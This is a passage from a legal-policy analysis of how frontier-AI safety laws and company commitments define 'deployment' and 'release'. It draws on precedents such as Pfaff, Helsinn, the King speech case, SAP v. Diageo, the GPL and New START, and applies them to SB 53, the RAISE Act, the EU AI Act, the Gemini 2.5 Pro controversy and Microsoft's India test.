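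The court held unanimously that the socket was on sale in April. It set two conditions that must both be met before the cut-off date. The product must be the subject of a commercial offer for sale, and the invention must be "ready for patenting". An inventor can meet the second condition by making a working version, or by preparing drawings detailed enough for a skilled person to build one. Pfaff's manufacturer had built the socket from his drawings, so they were detailed enough.

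The lower court had reached the same result by asking whether the invention was "substantially complete" when Pfaff sold it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test because inventors need to know when their year starts, and the test gives no clear date. Holbrook, in *The More Things Change, The More They Stay The Same*, blames the earlier confusion on the statute's failure to define "invention" properly. The Supreme Court preferred the first commercial offer because inventors can understand it and control its timing. The same reasoning favours triggers that leave a dated document, such as a signed order, over those that depend on how finished something is.

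Pfaff's case also separates the offer from the delivery, which few AI texts do. Suppose the developer in the invented history signs paid contracts with its twelve partners on day 30 for access from day 40. The model is on sale on day 30 under Pfaff's test, but the developer does not "make a frontier model available", in SB 53's wording, until day 40. The earlier date has an advantage for safety, because a company will find it harder to act on a bad risk assessment once it has promised access to paying customers.

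### A confidential sale

Developers often give partners early access under a confidentiality agreement. Patent law gives little support to those who feel that this isn't really a release. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Helsinn Healthcare S. A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc* (2019) concerned a drug for chemotherapy-induced nausea. Helsinn had licensed another company to sell a 0.25 mg dose in the United States and required it to keep the technical information confidential. Helsinn first applied for a patent on that dose nearly two years later.

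Congress had meanwhile rewritten the statute. The new text barred a patent if the invention was "in public use, on sale, or otherwise available to the public" before the application date, subject to a grace period. A reader could fairly take the last phrase to mean that everything on the list, including a sale, had to be available to the public. The trial court agreed with Helsinn that the sale did not count, because the published versions of the agreements left out the dose.

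The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Courts had treated secret sales as sales for years, and Congress presumably meant the same thing when it used "on sale" again. The Court considered the catchall phrase at the end of the list too small a change to alter that meaning. Mann, in *Opinion analysis*, was surprised that no justice dissented, since Justice Alito had expressed grave doubts at oral argument.

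A drafter who borrows a term from another field therefore also takes on the court decisions about it, and has to expressly reject the old meaning if it doesn't fit. If a safety framework's promise applies before "commercial release", a developer who argues that a confidential partner programme was not commercial should expect a critic to cite Helsinn.

### Two hundred thousand listeners and no publication

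Courts reached nearly the opposite result on "publication" in copyright law. Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech on 28 August 1963 to some 200,000 people and a live broadcast audience of millions. He took steps to register the copyright a month later. At the time, a work entered the public domain if its author made a "general publication" of it before meeting the federal requirements. CBS used long extracts from the speech in a 1990s documentary without paying, and argued that King had published the speech by giving it.

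The trial judge agreed and called the speech a possible "poster child for general publications". The Eleventh Circuit reversed in *Estate of Martin Luther King, Jr., Inc. v. CBS, Inc.* (1999). According to the lead opinion, a performance is not a publication, however large the audience. General publication normally requires the author to distribute physical copies in a way that gives the public control over them, or to display the work where anyone may copy it freely. If the author releases the work only to a select group, for a limited purpose and with no right to pass it on, that is a "limited publication" and the author loses no rights. The opinion treated the press coverage as a limited publication.

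The ruling was narrow. The court was deciding only whether CBS could win without a trial, so it left aside disputed evidence that organisers had handed out the text to the public and printed it in a newsletter. The two judges in the majority also gave different reasons. The parties later settled (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *King estate settles speech copyright dispute with CBS*), so no trial tested the evidence.

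For AI, this reasoning separates giving people access to a model from giving them copies of it. The model behind a chatbot with 100 million users would be unpublished, because the users see its answers but never receive the model. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download would be published even if only fifty people downloaded them. A promise tied to "publishing" a model could therefore exclude the most widely used systems. The drafter should state whether the promise applies when people get access, when they get a copy, or in either case.

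### Reaching software through other software

In *SAP v. Diageo* (2017), an English judge had to decide who was using a program when most of the people involved never saw it. Diageo, the drinks company, had licensed SAP's business software since 2004 and paid for it mainly by the number and category of "Named Users", people with authority to access it "directly or indirectly". Diageo's customers used to order by telephone, and call-centre staff typed the orders into the system. In 2011 and 2012, Diageo introduced Connect, an online portal where customers placed orders themselves. The portal ran on another company's platform and exchanged messages with SAP's software through a connecting program that Diageo had also licensed. SAP demanded more than £54 million in extra fees, beyond the £50 million to £61 million Diageo had already paid.

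The contract did not define "use" or "access". Kemp IT Law's *Indirect Software Licensing* (2020) quotes the judge as defining use as "application or manipulation" of the software and access as "acquiring visibility of, or connection to" it. Diageo's customers met those definitions when they ordered through the portal, but not when they had ordered by telephone, because then only the call-centre staff dealt with the software. The judge decided that Diageo owed additional fees and left the amount to be decided later.

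Sookman (2017), in *SAP wins major lawsuit based on indirect use*, argues that the case could easily have gone the other way. The contract listed categories of user and a price for each, and the judge found that the portal's customers fitted none of them. On Sookman's reading, SAP could charge for extra users in the listed categories but could not invent a new category years later and set its own price. He thinks the wording was at least ambiguous, which would have let Diageo rely on the rule that ambiguous terms are read against the party that drafted them. The judge considered the wording clear, so she did not reach that rule. Sookman's reading is attractive, but Diageo had agreed to a contract that included the words "directly or indirectly".

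A similar chain is common in AI. From day 40 of the invented history, a partner might build the new model into a customer-service tool that thousands of people use. On the judge's reasoning, those people already have access to the model, but a developer that promised an assessment before "public access" could say that such access begins on day 60, when the preview opens. Hunton & Williams' *Heightened audit risk for users of mySAP ERP and other SAP products* (2017) identified the key factor as whether the other systems could do their work without SAP's software. A drafter could turn this into a workable test by counting people as users of a model if the product they use would stop working without it.

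Measuring internal use by staff headcount would likewise miss automated systems that call the model. SAP eventually addressed this problem with new pricing, which Kemp IT Law says counts named people for direct access, and counts transactions or documents for access by bots and other software.

### A repair made by drafting

The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free-software licence, addresses network access in its text rather than leaving the question to courts. The licence lets anyone run, change and share a program, but those who share it must also provide the source code, the form of the program that people can read and edit. Version 2, from 1991, attached this duty to "distributing" the program, a word whose legal meaning varies between countries. Version 3, from 2007, replaced it with its own term, "convey", which covers anything that "enables other parties to make or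 receive copies". Under this definition, interacting with a user over a network, without transferring a copy, is not conveying.

This made an existing gap explicit. A company could improve a GPL program and run it as a website for millions of people without having to give them the source code, because no copy left its servers. Version 3 of the Affero General Public License (AGPL), also published in 2007, closes most of that gap. It keeps the definition of "convey" but separately requires anyone who modifies the program to offer the source code to all users "interacting with it remotely through a computer network".

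The AGPL adds a second trigger instead of stretching "convey" to cover websites. This is clearer because readers don't have to remember that "convey" no longer means handing something over. Drafters of AI rules can do the same by writing one duty for hosted access and another for releasing weights. However, a company that hosts an unmodified copy owes nothing under the AGPL's added section.

Version 3 of the GPL also makes an exception for contractors. A company may give a copy of a program to an outside firm that will modify or run it exclusively on the company's behalf and under its control, without granting that firm the usual freedoms in the company's own code. Any trigger based on "third parties" needs a similar exception for cloud providers. Otherwise, a developer could be said to have released its model by storing it on rented servers.

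### When a launch counts

Drug companies have fought over similar words for decades because large sums depend on their meaning. American law gives the first maker to challenge a brand-name drug's patent 180 days free of competition from later generic applicants. In 2000, that period could begin with the "first commercial marketing" of the drug under the maker's own application. Mylan had filed the first application for a 30 mg tablet of nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. After settling with Pfizer, the brand's owner, Mylan began selling a generic made by Pfizer rather than the tablet in Mylan's own application.

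The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that the 180 days had started anyway, and a federal court in West Virginia agreed in *Mylan Pharmaceuticals v. Thompson* (2001). Mylan had a decent argument from the literal wording, since it was not selling the drug "under" its application. But it was already profiting from the generic market, and its reading would have let it hold up competitors for as long as it liked. In 2003 Congress changed the law so that selling the brand's version expressly counts. An AI developer that assesses one model and then launches a smaller or renamed version could lead to the same dispute, so a trigger should identify the versions it covers.

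The FDA's regulation now defines commercial marketing as delivering the drug into interstate commerce "outside the control of" the applicant, excluding transfers for clinical investigation. People drafting AI rules could adapt this definition. The court in Nicholson's case also used control as a criterion and made an exception for genuine tests.

Whether an announcement is enough depends on the statute. In *Couture v. Playdom* (2015), David Couture had applied in 2008 to register "Playdom" as a trademark for writing and production services in film and other media. He said the name was already in use, but he had only a web page offering the services and had no customer until 2010. A federal appeals court held the registration void because the trademark statute requires the owner to have actually provided the service. Under the patent statute, by contrast, Pfaff's product counted as "on sale"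 before he had made it. A clause that starts at "launch" should therefore specify whether the announcement or the first delivery counts.

### Where the analogies fail

These tests give very different dates when applied to the invented history. The table assumes that the twelve partners sign paid, confidential contracts on day 30 and use the model in their ordinary business from day 40.

| Test | When the model meets it | Reason |
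| --- | --- | --- |
| On sale | Day 30 | The partners have ordered a finished model |
| Service actually provided | Day 40 | The partners start using it |
| Public use | Probably day 60 | Preview users have no duty of secrecy |
| General publication, or "conveying" | Never | No copy leaves the developer |

Each field chose its test for its own purpose, so none of these dates is the right one for safety. Patent law is meant to reward inventors without letting them take back what the public already has. In Nicholson's case, the U.S. Supreme Court excused the delay partly because the public gains when an inventor tests an invention properly before patenting it. The court did not consider whether the pavement might injure horses, because the case did not depend on it. Its argument is weaker for a dangerous product. If a safety assessment is meant to find risks before outsiders are exposed to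 them, it should come before any test on outsiders.

Judges also have less reason to read "deployed" narrowly out of sympathy for the developer than they had to read "publication" narrowly for authors. Courts invented "limited publication" because authors could lose their copyright through a small mistake. An AI company that reports too late may be fined, but it keeps its model. The people whom a narrow reading of "deployed" could harm are usually not parties to the case.

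Patent deadlines also fall after the event. Pfaff had a year from his first sale to file his application. A safety duty normally has to be finished by the time of the event, so a developer needs to recognise the trigger in advance. A test that a court can apply only by reconstructing people's intentions years later is of little use to an employee who has to decide whether a partner programme can open the next day.

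A hosted model can also be withdrawn, which is rarely possible with a sold product. Drafters can therefore allow limited access early and require the developer to end it if new evidence turns up, an option that patent law doesn't have. But withdrawal cannot undo a cyberattack already carried out with the model, and it does not work for published weights. The text should also specify whether the duty applies again if a developer withdraws a model in March and brings it back in June with changes. This question never arose for Pfaff, whose socket stayed on sale once he had sold it.

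### "Deployed" in a nuclear treaty

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Neither side would have trusted the other's opinion about what was deployed, so the negotiators defined "deployed" by things an inspector could see. A land-based missile was deployed if it was in or on a deployed launcher. A launcher was deployed if it contained a missile and was not a test launcher, a training launcher or a launcher at a space launch facility. The definition did not depend on whether the missile was on alert or whether its owner called it operational.

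The rest of the treaty let each country check these facts. They exchanged data on where their missiles and launchers were, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. They also set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise. It could discuss compliance, consider how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon, and agree on technical changes to the protocol without a formal amendment.

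An AI clause could use equally plain facts, such as the first date on which an account outside the developer could send the model a request, or the number of requests from internal accounts in a week. The developer's logs would normally contain both. But a developer can copy a model in minutes and run it in several data centres, whereas a missile silo stays in place and holds one missile. An inspector would need access to the logs and a way to check whether they were complete.

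Good definitions did not prevent every dispute under the treaty. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers that no longer counted towards the limits. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The commission last met in October 2021, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

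## Defining release to people outside the company

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" by a third party. New York adopted this definition when it amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois used it in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

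Congress may also adopt this wording. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, copies the state definition and adds only that the access must be "in interstate or foreign commerce". Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

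### What the shared wording settles

The definition avoids several problems that troubled courts in other fields. It doesn't contain "public" or "commercial", so free trials and private trials both count. It covers both hosted models ("use") and downloaded weights ("copying"). A court would probably find that the developer made the model available on the day access opened. If the partners' accounts in the invented history go live on day 40 and nobody logs in until day 47, the date would be day 40.

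Under SB 53, supplying a model to one customer counts as deployment, because the definition refers to "a third party" in the singular. A secrecy agreement doesn't change this. Suppose a developer supplies a new model to a single hedge fund and both want to keep the deal quiet. By the time the fund gets access, the developer must publish a report on its website that includes the model's release date and intended uses. It may redact trade secrets, but it must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, and it can't hide the model's existence. Access given mainly for evaluation is exempt, so the developer has a strong reason to call the hedge fund a tester.

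### Wider and narrower alternatives

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) went further, defining "deploy" as "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to one or more third parties. A company's own use therefore counted as deployment unless it fell under an exception for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The word "foreseeably" might have covered a developer that gave its weights to a distributor with a record of leaking them. It would also have made the date of deployment harder to determine, because that date would depend on what the developer could have predicted.

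That version also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act has no such ban. Legislators narrowed the definition too, even though a wide one would have been less costly for companies under the lighter duty, because publishing a report too early costs a company less than holding back a product.

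The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) did not define "deploy". The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, instead described the relevant events in the duty itself. A developer would have had to assess a model before using it "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance, and before making it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". This saves readers from looking up a definition, but the second condition leaves a gap. A developer could give its model to a foreign research institute, free of charge and for private use, and argue that the use was neither commercial nor public, whereas SB 53 would treat this as deployment.

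The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on the day SB 53 became law, defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". This could mean either that people outside the company get access or that the system itself leaves the company's custody, which happens when a developer publishes weights but not when it runs a chatbot on its own servers. The second reading would exempt most commercial models. A court would probably prefer the first, because the definition says it includes open-source release, which implies that it also covers other kinds. But the definition should make clear which reading applies, since the fine is at least $1 million a day.

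The bill also has no exception for testing, so sending a model to an outside safety tester would count as deployment. The bill allows deployment only if the developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme and supplies the information the government requests.

The EU's AI Act takes its terms from product law. The main duties for a general-purpose model apply once a provider places it on the market, which means making it available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list examples, including access through a programming interface, a public download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own servers, and a chatbot or phone app built on the model. The guidelines also cover some of a company's own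 use. They don't bind the courts, but they make it hard for a provider to argue that a hosted model isn't on the market.

Under the EU test, the release date depends on where the customers are. The text of SB 53 has no geographic limit, so the law may apply outside California, according to Morrison Foerster. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A Californian developer whose only outside customer is in Japan would probably have to produce a report under SB 53 but have no duties yet under the EU act.

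The table applies each definition to the invented history, assuming that the partners use the model in their ordinary business and that Europeans can join the preview. It does not cover the EU's rules on own use.

| Text | Event | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois act, FRONTIER Act | Model available to a third party | 40 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Any use, or model foreseeably available to a third party | 10 |
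| SB 1047 | Use beyond training and evaluation, or commercial or public availability | 10 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Access outside the developer's custody | 40, or never on the narrow reading |
| EU AI Act | First supply on the EU market | 40 if any partner is in the EU, otherwise 60 |

### Who counts as a third party

SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The law uses the term to add up a corporate group's revenue. It doesn't define "third party", although its definition of "deploy" depends on that term. The New York and Illinois laws don't define "third party" either.

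Google DeepMind and the driverless-car company Waymo both belong to Alphabet. Suppose Google lets Waymo's engineers use a model that it hasn't yet offered to anyone else. A critic could argue that this is deployment, because the legislature used the word "affiliate" elsewhere in the law but didn't exclude affiliates from "third party". Commercial contracts often define "third party" to exclude affiliates, which suggests that their drafters doubt the term does so by default. Google could reply that because the law treats the group as one business when measuring revenue, it should do the same for access. This reply is strong for a wholly owned company that works only for the group, but weaker for one with its own outside investors and customers, such as Waymo.

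Drafters who mention affiliates also have to define them properly. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that another entity controls in this way. Read literally, this definition excludes a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering control exercised "directly or indirectly".

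Contractors complicate the definition earlier in a model's life than partners do. If five of the 40 people who start using the model on day 10 work for a staffing agency, the developer has arguably made it available to a third party a month before any partner sees it. Contractors who label data or probe the model for weaknesses fall within the exception for developing and evaluating, but a contractor who uses it to write the company's payroll software does not. Most readers would still call that the developer's own use, because the contractor is doing the developer's work under its direction, but SB 53's definition does not use that test. SB 1047's whistleblower rules counted contractors and even unpaid advisers as employees if they helped to assess or manage the risk of critical harm, so the same person can be an employee under one clause of a law and an outsider under another.

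Many developers train and run models on rented servers, so a cloud company physically holds the weights. The exception for developing the model covers this during training, but from day 10 the same servers also run the model for the staff's everyday work. A court would probably still not find that the developer had made the model available to the host for "copying", because the developer gave the host the weights to store and run on the developer's behalf. A very literal reading that counted the host's access would also turn most internal use on rented servers into deployment, so the separate phrase "use it extensively internally" would add little. If the host starts selling access to its own customers, the answer changes, because the host and its customers are then using the model for themselves.

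An investor who only watches an employee type questions into the model can't use it, but one who is given a login can. The developer might say that this investor is "evaluating the frontier model". That's true in the ordinary sense of the words, but the legislature was presumably thinking of people who look for dangers and faults.

Government testers usually fall within the exception for the same reason, and more clearly, but an agency that uses the model for its own intelligence or benefits work does not. New York and Illinois both define "person" to cover only nongovernmental bodies. If a "third party" has to be a "person", a developer could supply a model to an entire defence ministry without deploying it. That reading is probably wrong, because the definition of "deploy" doesn't use the word "person", but a drafter can rule it out by adding "including a public body".

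### A partner who both tests and profits

SB 53 exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Suppose one of the twelve partners is a bank that pays half the normal price. From day 40, the model drafts replies to 10,000 customer letters a day, and every Friday the bank sends the developer a list of the model's mistakes. The access serves both the bank's business and the model's evaluation, so it may be unclear which purpose is primary.

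The exception is about making the model available, which the developer does, so the natural reading is that the developer's purpose decides whether it applies. The developer could then produce a memo showing that it wanted the Friday lists. If the bank's purpose counts as well, the memo would help less, since the bank mainly wants its letters answered. But if the customer's purpose counts, a developer could claim the exception for every free trial it offers, because a business on a trial is evaluating the model to decide whether to buy it, and SB 53 doesn't limit evaluation to safety evaluation.

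The U.S. Supreme Court has given "primary" two meanings. In *Malat v. Riddell* (1966), a tax case about whether a landowner held property "primarily for sale", it held that the word meant "of first importance". In *Board of Governors v. Agnew* (1947), it had ruled that a firm could be "primarily engaged" in underwriting securities if underwriting was a substantial part of its business, even if not the largest. In each case, the court chose the meaning that suited the law it was interpreting. The bank's arrangement would have a fair chance of exemption if testing only had to be a substantial purpose, but a poor chance if it had to be the most important one. SB 53's instruction to read the law liberally, so as to carry out its purposes, favours the stricter meaning.

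If the developer would keep the bank connected even without the Friday feedback lists, testing was probably not the main reason for the access. The volume also matters. A few hundred letters might have been enough to show how well the model handles complaints, so 10,000 a day looks like ordinary business.

A partner's purpose can also change. The bank may begin with a real trial on day 40 and depend on the model by day 55. SB 53 requires the report before or at deployment, but this case has no obvious moment of deployment, because access opened two weeks earlier and nobody made a new decision. Since the definition refers to "a third party", a court would probably consider each partner separately, and one partner with a commercial purpose would be enough to make the report due, whatever the other eleven were doing.

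Other versions of the exception would give different results. New York's first version did not include the word "primary". It exempted use and access for evaluation, with no allowance for mixed purposes, so it would not have covered answering customers' letters. It did cover evaluating "other frontier models", so it would have exempted a testing firm that borrows one model to grade another's answers. The present text may not. The Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to the exempt purposes. That helps a university that studies how a model reasons, but not a laboratory that uses the model to design proteins, because the laboratory is researching proteins, not the model. It may also help the bank's supplier, which could describe the arrangement as research into how the model performs in banking.

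### Project Glasswing

Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was wide but not public. The company gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, an update to the preview, for vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, for broader use.

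In everyday English, many people would say that Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview by early June, because they couldn't get it. Under SB 53's definition, Anthropic deployed the model when the first partner got access for its own defensive work, assuming the model exceeds the computing threshold. The exception for evaluation fits poorly, because a partner that looks for flaws in its own software is using the model to evaluate the software. Anthropic set up the programme to protect software, though it no doubt also learned a great deal about the model from its partners.

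The other definitions give more varied results. A promise tied to "general release" would not have applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 uses that phrase, so read literally, it would allow a programme like Glasswing to continue. SB 1047's test of "commercial" use would have been open to argument, since many partners would be using the model in their business even if they paid nothing. One partner inside the EU would probably have been enough to meet the EU's test.

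There is a reasonable case for treating such programmes more leniently, because the partners are vetted, the work is defensive, and delay gives attackers time. But SB 53 requires only a report, and developers can redact what they must to protect public safety or cybersecurity. The risks also grow as more organisations get access, because each brings more staff and more passwords that could be stolen. SB 53 does little about this, because it requires the report at first access and nothing further when a developer extends the same model from a few partners to 150 more, or to everyone. The FRONTIER Act might do more, because it defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights. Whether adding 150 organisations counts as a significant change would depend on regulations that the bill leaves to a Commerce Department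 official.

The federal government's terms don't match the states'. Faegre Drinker describes an executive order, signed on the same day as the Glasswing expansion, that sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government "prerelease access" to certain models. The government would also help choose trusted partners for early access. State law would normally exempt the government's testing, but not access by trusted partners who used the model to protect their own systems. A model could therefore be "prerelease" in the federal scheme and already deployed under SB 53.

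Three days after the June launch, Anthropic said that the government had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Drafters can learn from this that a definition based on who the recipient is works only if the developer can tell, at the moment of access, whether each person falls under it.

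### "Unreleased", "deployed" and "operate"

The state laws also use related words that they don't define. In the text AGORA reproduces, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". The weights behind a popular chatbot could count as unreleased because nobody outside the company has a copy. But a developer could argue that they were released when the product launched, which would end the duty at about the time the weights became most attractive to thieves. The FRONTIER Act uses "nonpublic model weights" in the corresponding provision, which removes most of the ambiguity.

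Illinois uses "deployed" for a period as well as an event. A large developer must keep its full audit reports for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years". The act defines how deployment begins but not how it ends. If a model's weights are published, the period never ends, since people will go on running their copies. For a hosted model, it presumably ends when the last outside user loses access, but a developer might argue that it ended when the model was closed to new customers.

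Under New York's amended RAISE Act, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The New York State Senate's text doesn't define "operate". A San Francisco company might have 30 engineers in Manhattan who use a new model for their own work before anyone outside has it. The company isn't deploying the model, but courts tend to assume that a separate word adds something, and the most obvious addition here is running a model without giving it to a third party. On that reading, the company must file or risk a penalty of $1,000 a day. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", which the act doesn't define. The drafters seem to have combined two terms that it does define, "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

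Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state opened registration in November, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. Most companies can avoid the argument over what "operate" means by registering anyway.

New York can also fix its wording more easily than California can. Its new office may adopt regulations to implement the act, and could use them to explain "third party" or "operate". California's annual review of definitions does not cover "deploy", although its criteria would suit the word well. The criteria favour definitions that are simple to apply and that people other than the developer can verify.

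### Choosing the boundary

A drafter first has to decide whether "outside the company" means outside the developer itself or outside its corporate group. Using the group is closer to how large firms work, and it avoids requiring a public report every time a sister company's technicians need access. But a conglomerate could then give 200,000 employees access to a model without that counting as deployment. Using the developer alone is stricter and easier to check against a payroll, but it requires an exception like the GPL's for contractors and hosts who act only on the developer's behalf. Under either option, the definition of internal use should cover everyone excluded from "third party", or some users will fall under neither definition.

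It is harder to decide how many outsiders must have access before a model counts as released. If the first outsider's access is the trigger, the developer's logs will show the date, and it will come before most of the harm that outsiders could do. But a report published that early may not describe safeguards that the developer is still building for the public. A trigger set at public access would have missed Mythos Preview, and it would miss a model sold only to governments. Developers could instead publish a short report at first outside access and a full one before the public can sign up. This would take more work but deal with both problems. Public access would also need a definition, for example that a person can get access without the developer's individual approval.

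For the testing exception, "sole purpose" is the simplest wording, and it would have settled the bank's case at once. But it would also exclude a hospital that tests a model on real patients' records and benefits from the results, which may be the most useful kind of test. A list of approved testers gives certainty, but it goes out of date and gives power to whoever keeps it. "Primary purpose" is flexible but leads to arguments about motives. It is better to keep "primary purpose" and add conditions that an outsider could check: a written test plan, an end date, a limit on the number of users, and a ban on using the results in the recipient's own operations unless the plan allows it. The hospital could meet these conditions with a 30-day trial on one ward, and the bank could meet them by cutting the 10,000 letters a day to a sample and having its own staff write the replies that went out.

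## Handling previews, limited tests and new versions

A developer can make a model available to the general public and still call this a test. Google did so in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five months later politicians and the company still disagreed about whether Google had kept its promises.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available free to anyone on 25 March 2025. Google said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but it did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model (OpenAI calls its version a system card). TIME reports that within days Google had extended the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, explaining on X that "we want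 to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". She said that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them before the production launch, when it would publish a card covering the tests it had already run.

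The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after public access began. By then Google was calling the model a "preview", although PauseAI describes it as essentially the same model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release. Google told them that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The update mentioned outside testers without naming them.

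On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and 15 other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In an open letter organised by PauseAI's UK branch, they argued that the word "experimental" "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. But it told TIME that it had given the institute this model only after releasing it on 25 March.

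### What Google had promised

Paragraph I of the Seoul text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies to assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". It doesn't mention publishing the assessment. If Google had finished an adequate assessment before 25 March, it kept this commitment whichever date counts as deployment, and didn't need to argue that the model was "experimental". If Bankston's suspicion was right, unfinished testing on 25 March was a breach on the lawmakers' reading, but on Google's reading the company still had until the production launch to finish.

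Paragraph I did not require government testing. Under it, companies "should" consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and home governments listed as examples. "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the paragraph, and "as appropriate" leaves most of the choice to the company. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. PauseAI seems to recognise these limits, since it accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I. Critics can still fairly ask why outside evaluation was not "appropriate" for a model that Google called its most intelligent.

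A drafter who wants government testing has to ask for it expressly. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems for pre-deployment testing, but three of the four had yet to provide access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

PauseAI has a stronger case under paragraph VIII, which commits companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess their models' risks. A company may involve no outsiders, but it has to say so. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked in April whether the UK or US institute had evaluated the model, and it confirmed the UK institute's role only in August. Google could argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and calls for a general account of its process rather than a list of testers for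 each model. That reading is possible, but a promise to explain loses most of its value if the company can take months to answer a yes-or-no question.

The wording on publication that hurts Google most comes from the commitments it made at the White House in July 2023. As SSTI, an American non-profit, summarises them, companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". A model that anyone can use for free is publicly released in the ordinary sense, whatever its maker calls it. However, the commitments set no deadline for the report. Google could argue that a card published on 16 April was still a report "for" the release of 25 March. Critics could answer that the reports were supposed to cover tests of the model's "fitness for deployment", and that readers need this information when they start using the model. The critics' reading makes better sense of the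 promise, but the text doesn't clearly rule out a delay of 22 days. The missing deadline probably helped Google more than the word "experimental", which was the focus of most of the public argument.

Google's approach also leaves a larger gap. If a card is due only at production launch, a model that never reaches that stage never needs one. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released it "as an experimental model only".

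### Microsoft's test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) wrote in a paper for the Bletchley summit that models that reached certain capability thresholds needed the board's review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in June 2024 that Microsoft had skipped this step. In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had been told that the board had not approved the test. He said that when the board learned of it, through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft's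 spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor to the board had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

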